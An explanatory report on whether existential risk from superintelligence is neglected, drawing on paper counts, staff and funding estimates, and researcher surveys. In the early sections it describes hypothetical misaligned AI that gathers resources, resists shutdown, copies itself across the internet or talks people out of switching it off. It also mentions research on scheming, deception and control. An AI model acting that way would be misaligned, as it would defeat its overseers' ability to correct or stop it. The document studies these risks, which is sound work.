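# Is existential risk from superintelligence neglected by science and government, and how much priority should it have?

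## What it means to say existential risk is neglected

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Researchers study such risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and, increasingly, artificial intelligence, since the leading AI companies openly aim to build systems that can do anything a human can do. Many of these researchers think scientists and governments pay far too little attention to the chance that AI much more capable than people will end human history.

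The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *The Problem* (2024) that laboratories are building technology that is likely to cause human extinction. It says this ought to set off a rapid policy response, but the pace of progress has instead caught governments and voters "flat-footed". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes nearly the opposite view in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He accepts that AI already does harm and carries many real risks, but thinks that "constant focus on absurd end-of-the-world fantasies has made the situation worse", and that the people he calls "Doomers" have raised perhaps a billion dollars. MIRI and Marcus disagree about how likely extinction is, how much attention it already gets, and whether that attention does any good. People tend not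 to separate these questions when they call the risk "neglected".

### Existential risk and superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "existential risk" in a 2002 essay. His definition, which Peter Singer quoted in a 2024 column for Project Syndicate, covers any outcome that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and severely reduce its potential. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) made two small changes. It required extinction to be "premature", meaning that it comes before humanity gets close to the greatest productivity and control over nature it could ever achieve. It also narrowed "potential" to potential for "desirable future development", so applying the definition requires some view of what a good future would be.

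Extinction is one of four classes of existential risk in Bostrom's scheme. Humanity might also survive but never reach technological maturity (permanent stagnation), reach it in a way that is irreparably flawed (flawed realisation), or reach it with good prospects and then ruin them (subsequent ruination). A world regime that permanently blocked technological change would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one. Bostrom also uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, not the biological species. If machines replaced people, whether that counted as an existential catastrophe might therefore depend on whether anything the machines did afterwards had value. Bostrom notes that most discussion has been about extinction.

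A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or loss of well-being on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity could recover. The world wars and the Spanish flu were disasters on this scale, and Bostrom points out that they barely show on a graph of world population over the past century. The line between global catastrophic risk and existential risk is not sharp. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) observes in *ASI existential risk* that an event that killed "only" hundreds of millions could set off war, ecological collapse or infrastructure breakdown, which might then lead to extinction.

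Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A superintelligence might be as far above people in intelligence as people are above frogs or field mice. MIRI's definition also requires economic, scientific and military ability. Rendall and colleagues regard such a system as only a theoretical possibility for now. Marcus scorns the extinction story but presumes that machines will eventually become superintelligent.

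A superintelligence might be fatal because it could pursue goals its developers did not intend. Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, not by writing in goals line by line. Many different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour, so a system may act well in training and then pursue something else when its circumstances change. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, more power and no interruptions, so a system with the wrong goals would have a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. It could harm people without malice. Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position to that of ants on land that a hydroelectric project is about to flood. People can correct a weak system, but Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet or talk people out of switching it off. They compare hoping to control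 it to small children hoping to control an adult. MIRI adds that progress is unlikely to stop for long at the human level, partly because transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Nielsen considers it a more basic danger that the knowledge and ability superintelligence brings would spread even if single systems refused dangerous requests, and a doomsday cult could end up with the design for a lethal virus.

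### From the atomic scientists to the autumn of 2026

Scientists have worried publicly about human self-destruction since the atomic bomb. In 1945, researchers from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn people about nuclear weapons. Bostrom's 2002 essay grouped nuclear war with threats from technologies that did not yet exist, including superintelligence. Bostrom later counted academic papers to support the claim that existential risk is neglected.

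The concern reached a much wider public with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) dates to 30 May 2023. The signatories called for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice such worries, and to let experts who held them see how many others did. Keeping the statement short helped, but it also let people sign without agreeing on a probability, a budget or a policy. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, went further in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, asking for the same level of effort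 that the world had put into preventing nuclear war.

The argument intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Coxon's post passed 150 million views and that a top Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Within a week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing that AI laboratories slow their most advanced research. In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, the columnist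 Parmy Olson (2026) argued that his warning was inadequate. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wanted governments to ban superintelligence without "waiting for another warning shot".

Others thought people were giving the idea too much credence. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls extinction by AI a story the AI industry has imposed. He is dismayed that so few commentators questioned whether the people who build a technology are the best judges of it.

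People were clearly talking about the risk by the end of that autumn. But the usual complaint of neglect is about a lack of resources and action, and 150 million views provide neither research funding nor legislation.

### Few resources, or fewer than the problem deserves

"Neglected" can be a description. A problem suffers resource neglect if few people work on it or little money goes to it. Anyone with good enough figures can check this, and people can agree on the figures even if they disagree entirely about the danger of AI.

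Calling a problem neglected can also be a criticism. A problem suffers unwarranted neglect when it gets less than its size and solvability justify. Singer makes this criticism in his column when he writes that governments are not treating existential risks, which for him include bioterrorism and climate change, "with anything like the seriousness or urgency they deserve". A table of budgets could not confirm this, because the claim is about what the risks deserve. Marcus's billion dollars could not refute it either, because whether a billion is far too much or far too little depends on whether the threat to eight billion people is real. To show that resource neglect is unwarranted, one must also judge how likely the catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and whether more effort would help.

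Opinions on the likelihood differ widely. Against Hubinger's 10%, Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, says he has "zero concerns" about human extinction in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or even whether one is possible. There is no past record from which to estimate the probability, as there is for asteroids. Bostrom therefore treats it as the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold given current evidence. In this sense, even an empty cave is unsafe if the person at its entrance cannot tell whether a lion lives there. On that reading, ignorance about superintelligence does not justify putting the risk at zero or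 at any particular high number.

As for how bad the catastrophe would be, Bostrom breaks this down into scope (how many people it affects, including future generations) and severity (how badly it affects each of them). Existential risks come at or near the top on both. Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, who is a sceptic, uses a formula that puts likelihood and damage together:

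R = H × E × V

Here R is the risk, H the probability of the hazard, E the exposure, meaning the value of what the hazard threatens, and V the vulnerability, the share of that value the hazard would destroy. A 1% chance of a flood that would destroy 30% of the value of a £1 million house is a risk of 0.01 × £1,000,000 × 0.3, or £3,000. For extinction, the exposure is at most every human life from the date of the disaster until the sun burns out. Benthall grants that this is enormous but objects that much more mundane losses are far more likely, and that "AI" is too vague a name for a hazard. The objection has some force, since a probability means little until someone says which systems would do what to whom, but it affects H and doesn't change the size of E.

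Neither Bostrom's breakdown nor Benthall's formula has a term for whether anyone can do something about the risk, so neither can settle how much money a problem should get. For example, physicists cannot rule out that empty space could drop into a more stable state. If this happened anywhere, the change would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, without warning. Bostrom mentions the possibility that such a change began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach us at any moment. Governments spend essentially nothing on protection against it. This is almost complete resource neglect, but it is not a mistake, because no known defence exists and no one has a plausible idea for one.

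Few people think superintelligence is like that, since people would have to build it and could choose not to. MIRI thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe. It is less clear that research can help. Hubinger admits that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, and Marcus complains that none of the safety work that "Doomers" have sponsored has led to a demonstrated, implemented solution. Both remarks could be true because the field is too small for its task, but they could equally be true because money cannot solve the problem.

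More effort could even do harm. Nielsen argues that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds up progress towards dangerous capabilities. Marcus thinks that every alarm about extinction brings the AI companies more investment. Rendall and colleagues want governments to take the danger far more seriously, but they concede that the present complacency has a benefit, since policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it. A treaty, a research grant and a publicity campaign may have quite different effects, so the case that neglect is unwarranted could hold for one kind of effort and fail for another.

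### Expected value

The usual way to combine the three judgements is to calculate an expected value: the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With probabilities p and values v, that is

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose a government can fund one of two programmes that cost the same. A vaccination campaign is certain to save 1,000 lives, so its expected value is 1,000 lives. A sea wall will save 300,000 lives if a great storm comes, which has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, and none otherwise. Its expected value is 0.01 × 300,000 + 0.99 × 0, or 3,000 lives. By this measure the wall is three times as good, even though it has a 99% chance of saving no one.

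The same calculation applies to extinction. Suppose a third programme, at the same cost, would lower the probability that everyone dies, from 1% to 0.99%. With eight billion people alive, that reduction of one in ten thousand would save an expected 800,000 lives, far more than either the vaccines or the wall. The calculation depends only on the change in probability, so an estimate as high as Hubinger's does not by itself show that a given programme is worth its cost. A high estimate matters mainly because a large risk can be reduced by more than a small one.

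The result is also no more reliable than the guess about that change. If the programme achieves a thousandth of what its backers expect, the figure falls from 800,000 lives to 800, and the vaccines would save more. If the programme hastens the technology it was supposed to make safe, as Nielsen fears, the figure is negative. But these sums count only people alive today. Bostrom also counts future generations, which makes the stakes so large that he proposes a rule of thumb, maxipok, under which anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should try above all to avoid existential catastrophe.

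## Counts of research papers, staff and money

### Papers about human extinction

In August 2012 Bostrom tried to measure how much academics neglect existential risk, using Scopus, a large commercial index of academic publications. His chart compares the number of papers on dung beetles, snowboarding, zinc oxalate (a chemical compound) and human extinction, which had the fewest. Bostrom considered the other three topics less important, and presented the chart as an illustration of academics' priorities.

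Searching for a phrase is a rough way to measure a field. Papers about dung beetles almost always contain the words "dung beetle", but a paper on nuclear winter or an engineered virus can bear directly on human extinction without using the phrase. Bostrom concedes in a note that much research deals with individual existential risks. Work on existential risk, or human extinction, as a subject in its own right was rare in 2012.

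A blog post from February 2019, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction*, repeated the exercise on Google Scholar for work published since 2018. Dung beetles got 1,830 results and "human extinction" got 449, a ratio of about four to one. Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" to the search raised the second figure to 940, and adding asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts raised it to 1,180. Excluding bare citations cut the dung beetle results to 1,080, slightly fewer than the results for the risks. But in a sample of the results, the beetle papers were about beetles, while many of the risk papers had nothing to do with existential risk. Some were physics papers that matched "gamma ray". Without those, there were again more papers on dung beetles.

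The ratio depends heavily on the search terms, but human extinction was not a large academic topic under any sensible choice of terms. That is evidence of resource neglect, at least in academic publishing. According to the blog post, the ratio is weak evidence about total effort, since governments probably spend far more time and money on threats to human survival than on dung beetles.

Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity*, which covered Bostrom's paper when it came out, called the complaint about beetles and snowboarding "amusingly wrong-headed", because somebody will make a life's work of any topic that exists. This is a fair defence of entomologists, who could not easily switch to studying superintelligence anyway, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's point about proportion. The chart alone can't establish that point, though. It shows that extinction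 has fewer papers than dung beetles, which is too few only if extinction matters more and additional papers would help.

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, made a much more careful count. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue about as broad as Scopus, for documents with "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, abstract or, where available, full text. Many of the 3,437 results were irrelevant, since some writers use "existential risk" for things like the danger an illness poses to a patient. The team therefore linked documents that cite the same references, discarded those with almost no links to the others, sorted the rest into clusters, and removed the clusters that most of the team judged irrelevant. This left 1,105 documents.

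The literature on catastrophic risks grew by about 23% a year, from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, although some mention the risks only in passing. AI is the largest topic, and climate change is a close second. The field is still small, and a few authors write a large part of the literature. Its output dipped in 2020, although scientific publishing as a whole did not. The number of papers on pandemics rose that year, and Jehn and colleagues suggest that people who normally study other catastrophes had turned to COVID-19.

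Their figures measure a research community with its own vocabulary, and they say the literature relevant to these risks is much larger. Nuclear war, for example, does not form a cluster of its own in their data, even though scientists have studied it for about as long as human-caused climate change. The count of 150 documents a year is therefore almost no guide to how well humanity understands nuclear war. The figures may miss less of the research on superintelligence, because the people who worry about it often use the term "existential risk". But most technical work on making AI safe does not use the term, so several groups have counted that work separately.

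### AI safety as a share of AI research

The usual estimate that 2% of AI research is about safety comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University group that tracks research trends. In 2024, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that researchers had released about 30,000 AI safety articles between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated about 45,000 for 2018–2023. The annual number of safety articles roughly quadrupled over those years, but their share was still about 2% because the rest of AI research also grew.

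ETO has since updated its data to cover 2019–2024, and its country tables allow a newer estimate of the share. Its *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. Its table for AI as a whole lists 459,932 articles with Chinese authors, or 25% of the total, which implies about 1.84 million AI articles. Safety's share is therefore about 3%. This is about half as high again as the older share, but the two are not reliably comparable, because the percentages are rounded and, as ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* explains, ETO had improved its data on authors and its classification of fields between the two estimates.

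Safety made up 4.5% of American articles on AI and 1.5% of Chinese ones in 2019–2024. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported ETO figures for 2017–2021 of 5% for the United States and 1% for China. The American share hardly changed. The world figure is lower than the American one partly because China produces a quarter of all AI articles but only 12% of those on safety.

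Researchers read existing safety work, and neighbouring fields do not seem to ignore it. In the 2018–2023 data, the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article.

ETO's count of safety papers depends heavily on its definition of safety research, which covers any research on making AI systems do their job in the real world with "minimal adverse side effects". ETO deliberately made the definition broad, so it includes papers on gender bias in a hiring tool and on whether a self-driving car can read a dirty road sign. Staff at ETO's parent centre used the definition to label sample articles as safety research or not. ETO then wrote simple rules, mostly based on keywords, to imitate those labels, and kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time when they flagged an article. It used these rules to label a much larger set of articles, then trained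 a classifier on that set to sort the whole collection.

The same definition leaves out some work on existential risk. It normally excludes research agendas, arguments about what AI ethics should contain, and studies of indirect effects, such as whether widespread AI could destabilise governments. Papers on public policy are less likely to qualify, and much of Bostrom's own writing probably would not. The share of research on the danger from superintelligence could therefore be higher or lower than 2%, although most of the work counted in that figure is clearly about something else.

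A 2026 project used a narrower definition of safety than ETO and covered only the 55,794 papers that the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety, meaning the risks of advanced or misaligned systems; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. Much of what ETO counts as safety would fall into the second or third class. The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total, as safety. It also assigned each of these to one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to it.

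| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The share rose about 25-fold in seven years, mostly after 2023. This late rise explains why the 8.3% figure is consistent with ETO's 2%. From 2019 to 2024, the share among conference papers was only 1.9%. ETO's data end just as growth accelerates, so its 2% figure predates most of the work and no longer describes the state of the field.

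Safety papers also make up a growing part of the conferences' expansion. The conferences accepted 3,344 more papers in 2025 than in 2024, and 374 of the additional papers, about 11%, were on safety. Safety's share of all accepted papers is rising, but the difference between the number of safety papers and the number of other papers keeps growing.

The project can misclassify papers because its model is given only titles and abstracts, and because the line between safety and neighbouring subjects such as explainability is unclear. It also relies on conference proceedings, which leave out the workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts where a large part of safety research appears. The figures are therefore better evidence of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning than of how much safety research exists.

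### How the definition changes the result

The four classes settle what counts as safety, but people who worry about superintelligence may want to draw the line elsewhere. Four topics make up most of the 2,328 papers. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, has 657. Adversarial robustness, which is about resisting inputs that someone has designed to make a model fail, has 298. Red-teaming, or attacking a model deliberately to find its weaknesses, has 286, and safeguards against misuse have 199. Without them the count is

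2,328 − (657 + 298 + 286 + 199) = 888

and 888 of 55,794 papers is 1.6%, compared with 4.2% before.

There is a good case for leaving these topics out of the count. Companies would pay for most of this work even if nobody had thought of superintelligence, because customers don't want a chatbot that strangers can trick into insulting them. Also, a method that stops an image classifier from mistaking a panda for a gibbon may be irrelevant to a system smarter than its designers.

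There is also a good case for keeping them in the count. Good behaviour in training does not reveal a system's goal, so looking inside the system may be one of the few ways to find it. Safeguards are relevant to Nielsen's worry about a doomsday cult that asks an AI for a lethal virus. If developers cannot stop today's models from complying with a cleverly worded harmful request, it is hard to see how they would control a much more capable model.

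Alignment training accounts for 457 of these papers. It includes a lot of work that makes chatbots more helpful, and Nielsen argues that such work speeds up dangerous capabilities. Without alignment training, 431 papers remain, or 0.8%. Only 48 papers in eight years, fewer than one in a thousand, fall under the three topics closest to the story of an AI that turns against its developers: scheming and deception (34); control, which means limiting the damage an untrustworthy system could do (9); and "model organisms", which are models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them (5). This count probably understates the work on these topics more than on others, because so much of it appears outside conferences.

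The same set of papers gives a share from under 0.1% to 4.2%, depending on where the boundary is drawn. The upward trend is more robust than the exact share. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, interpretability overtook it in 2023, and work on scheming, monitoring and dangerous capabilities has grown from almost nothing.

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom warned that new money for existential risk might go to minor risks that established disciplines could study with familiar methods, rather than to harder subjects such as machine superintelligence. The conference figures fit that warning, but they would be much the same if researchers had simply started with the problems they knew how to solve.

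*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a 2026 post by a former trader who was new to the field, gives a harsher judgement. The author started with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's model Claude read the ones it confidently classed as safety research. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers. The author thinks most of them are not substantive, because academics write to build a reputation and not to lower the odds of catastrophe. This is one newcomer's impression, and citation counts and career incentives shape every academic field. But the conference project's data cannot be used to refute it, because they include no score for relevance to existential risk. The project left that score out because language models judged relevance poorly and people sometimes contradicted each other.

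More encouragingly, most of the growth in safety papers comes from researchers outside the dedicated field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organisation or funder on the project's list of AI safety specialists, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The list is incomplete, but the project estimates that it missed only about 10% of affiliations, which is far too little to explain the change. Some mainstream scientists have probably taken up the problem, which would make the complaint that science ignores it out of date, while others are probably using "safety" as a convenient label for work they would have done anyway.

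### Staff

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same author estimated 400 for 2022, including 300 in technical research. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each work half-time on safety count as one.

The author listed organisations and guessed the size of each from its staff page, LinkedIn and publications. The estimates for the AI companies' technical teams are 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These 90 people make up about 15% of the technical total. The list also includes public bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, with 75 people across both categories.

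One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. The count included only teams that work on safety full-time, and its author agreed that this could miss many employees who work on it some of the time. The conference papers support the reader's objection, since researchers from Google DeepMind appear on 107 of the safety papers, those from OpenAI on 74 and those from Anthropic on 51.

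Another reader noticed that the author's figures for past years keep going up. The 2022 version put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, and the 2025 version put it above 100. If the latest figures are too low in the same way, the reader estimated, the true number of technical researchers is 50% to 100% higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 of them and a total of 1,400 to 1,700. The author replied that part of the increase comes from the new model, which assigns each organisation its present staff for every year since it was founded. It therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, when the company had only just started.

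That shortcut also makes growth look slower than it was, because it inflates the numbers for the early years. The author's fitted curve has technical safety staff growing by 21% a year, and a reader pointed out that the number of people working on AI capabilities seems to grow by 30% to 40%. If so, safety is falling further behind, but the understated growth rate makes the comparison shaky. The jump from 400 to 1,100 makes growth look faster than it was, because the later list includes more organisations.

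Safety's share of conference papers has risen quickly, while its share of staff may not have risen at all. The two counts mostly cover different people. A professor who publishes one interpretability paper a year adds to the conference figures but not to staff counts based on lists of safety organisations.

The number of people entering the field has grown greatly since 2025. According to one estimate from spring 2026, between 2,000 and 2,500 people would finish technical safety fellowships, which are short research training programmes, that year. That is about twice the entire full-time field of 2025. Not all of them will stay. MATS, one of the most prestigious programmes, reports that 80% of its earlier alumni went on to work in AI safety, but the share may be lower for less selective programmes. Organisations also say they lack senior researchers to supervise the juniors they already have,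 so the field could be small and still unable to absorb more beginners.

### Money

Spending is harder to count than staff, partly because a company can describe the same work as safety or as product development. Training a chatbot to follow instructions, for example, makes it less likely to do harm and also easier to sell.

Staff numbers allow a rough estimate of spending. If each full-time person costs an illustrative $250,000 a year, including computing and overheads, 1,100 people cost $275 million a year and 1,700 cost $425 million. That is about 0.3% to 0.4% of every $100 billion that companies and investors put into AI in a year. The billion dollars that Marcus says "Doomers" have raised would pay for 1,100 people for less than four years. The assumed cost per person may be too low, because experiments on the largest models need a lot of computing, and the companies' real spending could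 be several times higher.

Philanthropic money for AI safety seems to come largely from one foundation, so the non-profit side of the field probably depends heavily on that foundation's judgement. The safety papers at the three conferences acknowledge Open Philanthropy 120 times, the Long-Term Future Fund 10 times and the Future of Life Institute 8 times. These counts are not shares of spending, because an acknowledgement might be for a small travel grant or for several years of salaries. Only a few dozen people worldwide work on awarding AI safety grants, which is too few for the field's needs, so some good projects may go unfunded even when donors are willing to give.

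Whether these numbers are small depends on what they are compared with. In a discussion of the staff estimates, their author listed some other large technical projects, using figures that ChatGPT had found on the web. The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people, while the Human Genome Project had about 3,000 researchers and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine about 2,000. The author concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. A reader replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

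Even with better figures, these comparisons would have a weakness. The genome researchers knew what a finished genome would look like and roughly how to get there, so more laboratories meant faster progress. Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no such plan yet for superintelligence. If the missing element is an idea, the closest precedent on the author's list may be the law of universal gravitation, which one person worked out.

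## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

Few people work on extinction risk from AI, perhaps because scientists ignore it, or perhaps because they have considered it and judged it small. If they have good reasons to think it is tiny, giving it few resources is the right response. The two largest surveys of AI researchers seem to conflict on whether researchers think the risk is small. In one, 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. In the other, between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

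### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who had posted AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers share work before journals publish it. The University College London (UCL) team collected 43,325 papers from January 2020 to February 2024, identified 165,226 authors and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey, but it analysed answers from only 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

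O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, placing some in two or three. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%. The team rounds this to 3% and presents it as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and in policy.

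The category is narrow, though. Separate categories cover "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Together with the 3%, these add up to 12%, which is an upper limit because one answer can appear in several categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concedes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment. Some people in the malicious use category may also have had a man-made plague in mind, but the respondent whom the team quotes as an example explicitly rejects the idea of a rogue superintelligence. Even on a generous count, nearly nine in ten researchers were most worried about something else.

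About half of the respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. The survey predates the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and AI agents that can carry out long tasks by themselves, so researchers may well worry more now.

### What probability they give it

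In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. It wrote to everyone it could reach, offered them $50 each, and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

In one question, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst outcome received at least 10% from 38% of respondents. Grace and colleagues also gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Depending on the question,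 between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, assuming machines that outperform people at everything | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

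Several researchers objected to the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and disliked having to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. But that assumption applies only to the top row of the table, which has the lowest mean, so it does not explain the high figures.

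Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it because the questions do not specify how extinction would happen. This is a better objection, because someone who answers 5% with no particular scenario in mind may only mean that they cannot rule extinction out. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that busy senior people ignore survey invitations.

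Critics also noted that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which support work on extinction risk. Grace replied that opinions within the group vary, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments. Her team kept the invitation vague so that people worried about AI would not be more likely to respond, and found no large bias when it checked. The UCL team is publicly funded, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), but it isn't neutral either, since it urges policymakers to deal with present harms "rather than speculating on future potential risks".

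A more serious problem is that the answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the median in the bottom row of the table should not be higher than the one in the second row, but it is twice as high. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the mention of control seems to have raised the estimates. Other wordings had larger effects. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they first saw examples of the odds of rare events.

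AI researchers are not especially good at forecasting AI, either. They expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published a solution to one of these, found by AI agents, less than three years later.

The survey is therefore poor evidence that the probability of extinction is 5% rather than, say, 0.5% or 20%. It is much better evidence that AI researchers as a group do not regard extinction as absurd, since 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%.

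### Why both results can be true

A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity could easily name misinformation when the UCL team asks for one worry, because they see AI fill the internet with it every day. That researcher would count among the pessimists in the AI Impacts survey and also among the 97% in the UCL survey. If every researcher considered extinction their second greatest worry, nobody would have named it in the UCL survey. The AI Impacts survey has the opposite weakness, because its questions bring up extinction to people who might never have thought of it.

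This makes the results compatible, but the researchers' views are still hard to understand. A 10% chance of eight billion deaths is an expected loss of 800 million lives, and it is hard to see how misinformation could do as much expected harm. Researchers who give such a figure and worry more about something else may not rank their worries by expected harm, or may not have much confidence in their own figure. They are probably not thinking of a danger many centuries away, since limiting the question to the next 100 years left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points.

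The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave similarly mixed answers to other questions. Fifty-four percent called alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. About 55% thought people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

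Seventy per cent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had. This is the closest result in either survey to a judgement that the neglect is unwarranted, and most of the respondents work on something other than safety. However, the survey defined safety research to include work on interpretability and on policy to maximise AI's public benefits, as well as long-term existential risks. The result therefore shows that most AI researchers think safety research in this broad sense gets too little priority, but not how much of the increase they would devote to preventing extinction.

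### Unfamiliarity and selection

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of the people he had emailed. Most were academics who had published at a leading conference. He wanted to test an idea that people who worry about extinction often suspect is true, that their colleagues would worry too if they knew the arguments. In his summary, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

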